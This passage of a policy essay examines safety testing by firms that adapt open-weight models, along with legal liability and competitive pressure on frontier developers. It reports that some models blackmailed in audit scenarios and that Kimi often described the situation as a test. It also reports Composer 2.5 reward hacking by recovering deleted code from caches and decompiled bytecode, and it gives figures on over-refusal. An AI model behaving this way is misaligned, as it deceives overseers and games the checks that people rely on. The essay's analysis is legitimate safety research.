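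The firm may not want the filter anyway, because it blocked most of the harmless requests on a test of overcautious refusals. Without it, Kimi refused 86.5% of unsafe requests and only 4% of harmless ones, which suggests that the weights themselves contain fairly good safeguards.

DeepSeek V4 Pro did very badly on the blackmail tests but resisted standard jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) better than Claude Sonnet 4.6. A single safety score would hide that difference. One person ran this small audit, with about 100 attempts per blackmail test. Kimi's output also described the situation as a test in most of the blackmail attempts, so the model might behave differently in real use.

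Governments could provide better tests, but adapting firms can't count on getting them in time. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* warned application developers that weak security in DeepSeek's models might put them at risk. A former State Department official writes in Just Security, a law and policy journal, that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release but the results went unpublished for months. The Kimi K3 assessment came out much faster, a week after Moonshot launched the model and a few days before the weights were available.

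### What Cursor and Harvey have published

Cursor has published useful information about reliability. It says it used AI monitoring tools to catch Composer 2.5 cheating on its training tasks. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the deleted code. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a piece of software.

Cursor has a strong commercial reason to look for this kind of cheating, because a model that learns to game its training tasks will be less useful to programmers. The company has less to gain from checking whether Composer would help a criminal write malware, since most of the harm would fall on people who aren't its customers.

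The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes no tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests or whether training changed Kimi's safeguards. Cursor compared possible base models on coding ability and efficiency, not on safety. Cursor did test whether Composer 2 would edit code when a user had only asked a question, and how well the model handled interruptions. It also restricted the model's internet access during training.

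Safeguards can make a model look worse on benchmarks. In Cursor's results for GPT-5.4, OpenAI's safety filters refused five Terminal-Bench tasks, and Cursor scored each one as a failure. A buyer who looked only at the total would mistake those refusals for a lack of ability.

Harvey reports only legal benchmarks for Tenet. It gives no results on misuse or on whether two months of training weakened Kimi K3's safeguards, though either company may have run such tests privately. Some of Harvey's work does improve reliability. For example, its adapted model for extracting data learned to leave a question unanswered when it didn't apply to a document.

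Basic safety tests would cost little. Asking Kimi K3 1,840 unsafe questions, with 2,000-token replies, would cost about $55 at its price of $15 per million output tokens. Testing 100 versions during training would cost about $5,500, a tiny part of Harvey's budget. Staff time, checks on the automated judge, and retraining for a model that failed would cost much more. Even so, the price of testing doesn't explain why adapting firms publish so few results.

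### Who is legally responsible

European Union law requires the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model to document the model and publish a summary of its training data, among other duties. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain when a firm that adapts a model becomes a provider itself. The main test, which the Commission calls indicative, is whether the firm used more than a third as much computing as went into training the original model. A firm that becomes a provider this way has duties only for its changes.

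An adapting firm crosses that line when the base model accounts for less than 75% of the total computing. By the estimates given earlier, Kimi K2.5 accounts for at most 40% of the computing behind Composer 2, so Cursor is almost certainly a provider if it offers Composer 2 in the EU.

Cursor might face stricter duties too. EU law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and its provider must then test for serious risks and reduce them. Synopticon's estimates imply that Cursor's own training took 1.2–1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, but they are rough enough that the true figure may be below the threshold.

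Harvey is probably well below the one-third threshold. Its training took about 216,000 chip-hours, or 7.8 × 10²³ operations, assuming each chip averaged 10¹⁵ operations a second. Moonshot hasn't said how much computing Kimi K3 took, but scaling up the estimate for Kimi K2.5 in proportion to the number of parameters gives about 10²⁵ operations. On that estimate, Harvey added less than 8%. Even if K3 took no more computing than K2.5, Harvey added only about 20%.

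The amount of computing a firm uses to adapt a model is a poor guide to whether it has weakened the model's safeguards. Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw safeguards weaken in training runs on a single chip, which are far too small to reach the rule's threshold for a large model. The rule therefore covers Cursor but could miss a small company that removed a model's safeguards in an afternoon. Other laws may still apply to that company's product, especially in areas such as medicine.

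American law is less settled. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026), none of the three main proposals in Congress had become law by 4 December. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Its effect on firms that adapt others' models would depend on whether the final text treated them as developers. If it didn't, a firm could weaken a model's safeguards and leave the original developer to face the claim.

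Laufer and colleagues get their best results from rules for both the supplier and the adapting firm, but an American court may struggle to collect damages from a foreign supplier, such as a Chinese company that gives its weights away. Congress could more easily regulate the American firms that host or adapt those weights. Because such a rule would cover only one side, it would need to be strict enough to avoid backfiring.

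### Whether competition squeezes frontier developers

Frontier developers do safety research that firms adapting open-weight models are unlikely to replace. Much of the cost is fixed, so companies with more revenue can afford it more easily. A hypothetical safety budget of $500 million a year would take 0.7% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate and 1.25% of OpenAI's. The same budget would be about two and a half times Moonshot's annualised revenue in April and more than Harvey's in August. If spending on AI moves from two large developers to hundreds of smaller companies, total revenue could rise while fewer companies can afford this research.

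Competition can also make developers hurry. Every extra week of testing delays revenue from a new model, and the delay costs more if cheaper rivals will soon catch up. OpenAI is already losing more than a dollar for every dollar it takes in, so its investors might well see safety research as an easy place to save money.

But adapting firms often need less safety work than a frontier developer. A customer-service company can block its model from running code and limit it to discussing orders and refunds. The company can then test those few uses thoroughly, which is impossible for a model that anyone can use for anything. A mistake is also more likely to cost an adapting firm money. If Harvey's product invents a court case, the law firm that relied on it may cancel its contract.

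Buyers reward some kinds of safety. Large customers often require security and privacy certifications, so a frontier developer with a good security record can charge more. But a bank usually cares much more about protecting its own data than about whether the same model could help someone attack a hospital. Competition for such customers is likely to increase spending on privacy and reliability more than on preventing misuse.

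### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic recently provided a test of whether a leading developer can delay training without serious harm to its business. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, but it has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its filters against misuse.

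A rough calculation suggests that Anthropic can easily afford a six-week delay in releasing a new model. Its annualised revenue of $81 billion comes to about $1.6 billion a week. If that revenue fell as fast as a frontier model's share typically does on OpenRouter, halving every 12 weeks, Anthropic would lose about $1.4 billion over the six weeks, or 1% of its cash and available credit. Most of its customers probably switch more slowly than OpenRouter's, although some of those who left might not return.

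Open-weight models are unlikely to catch up during the delay. A six-week pause would use up less than half of the closed models' 93-day lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro, even if closed developers made no other progress. OpenAI and Google are closer rivals, and if either releases a much better model early next year, Anthropic could lose far more than calculated.

The delay may not improve safety very much either. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. But six weeks of work on security could be valuable if it prevents someone from stealing the next model.

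The pause on releases will be a harder test because it has no end date. Anthropic depends on recent models for most of its revenue, so a pause of several months could cost it much more than the training delay. A developer with less money or a weaker position would have even more trouble waiting. Moonshot, for example, needs strong new models to attract investors.
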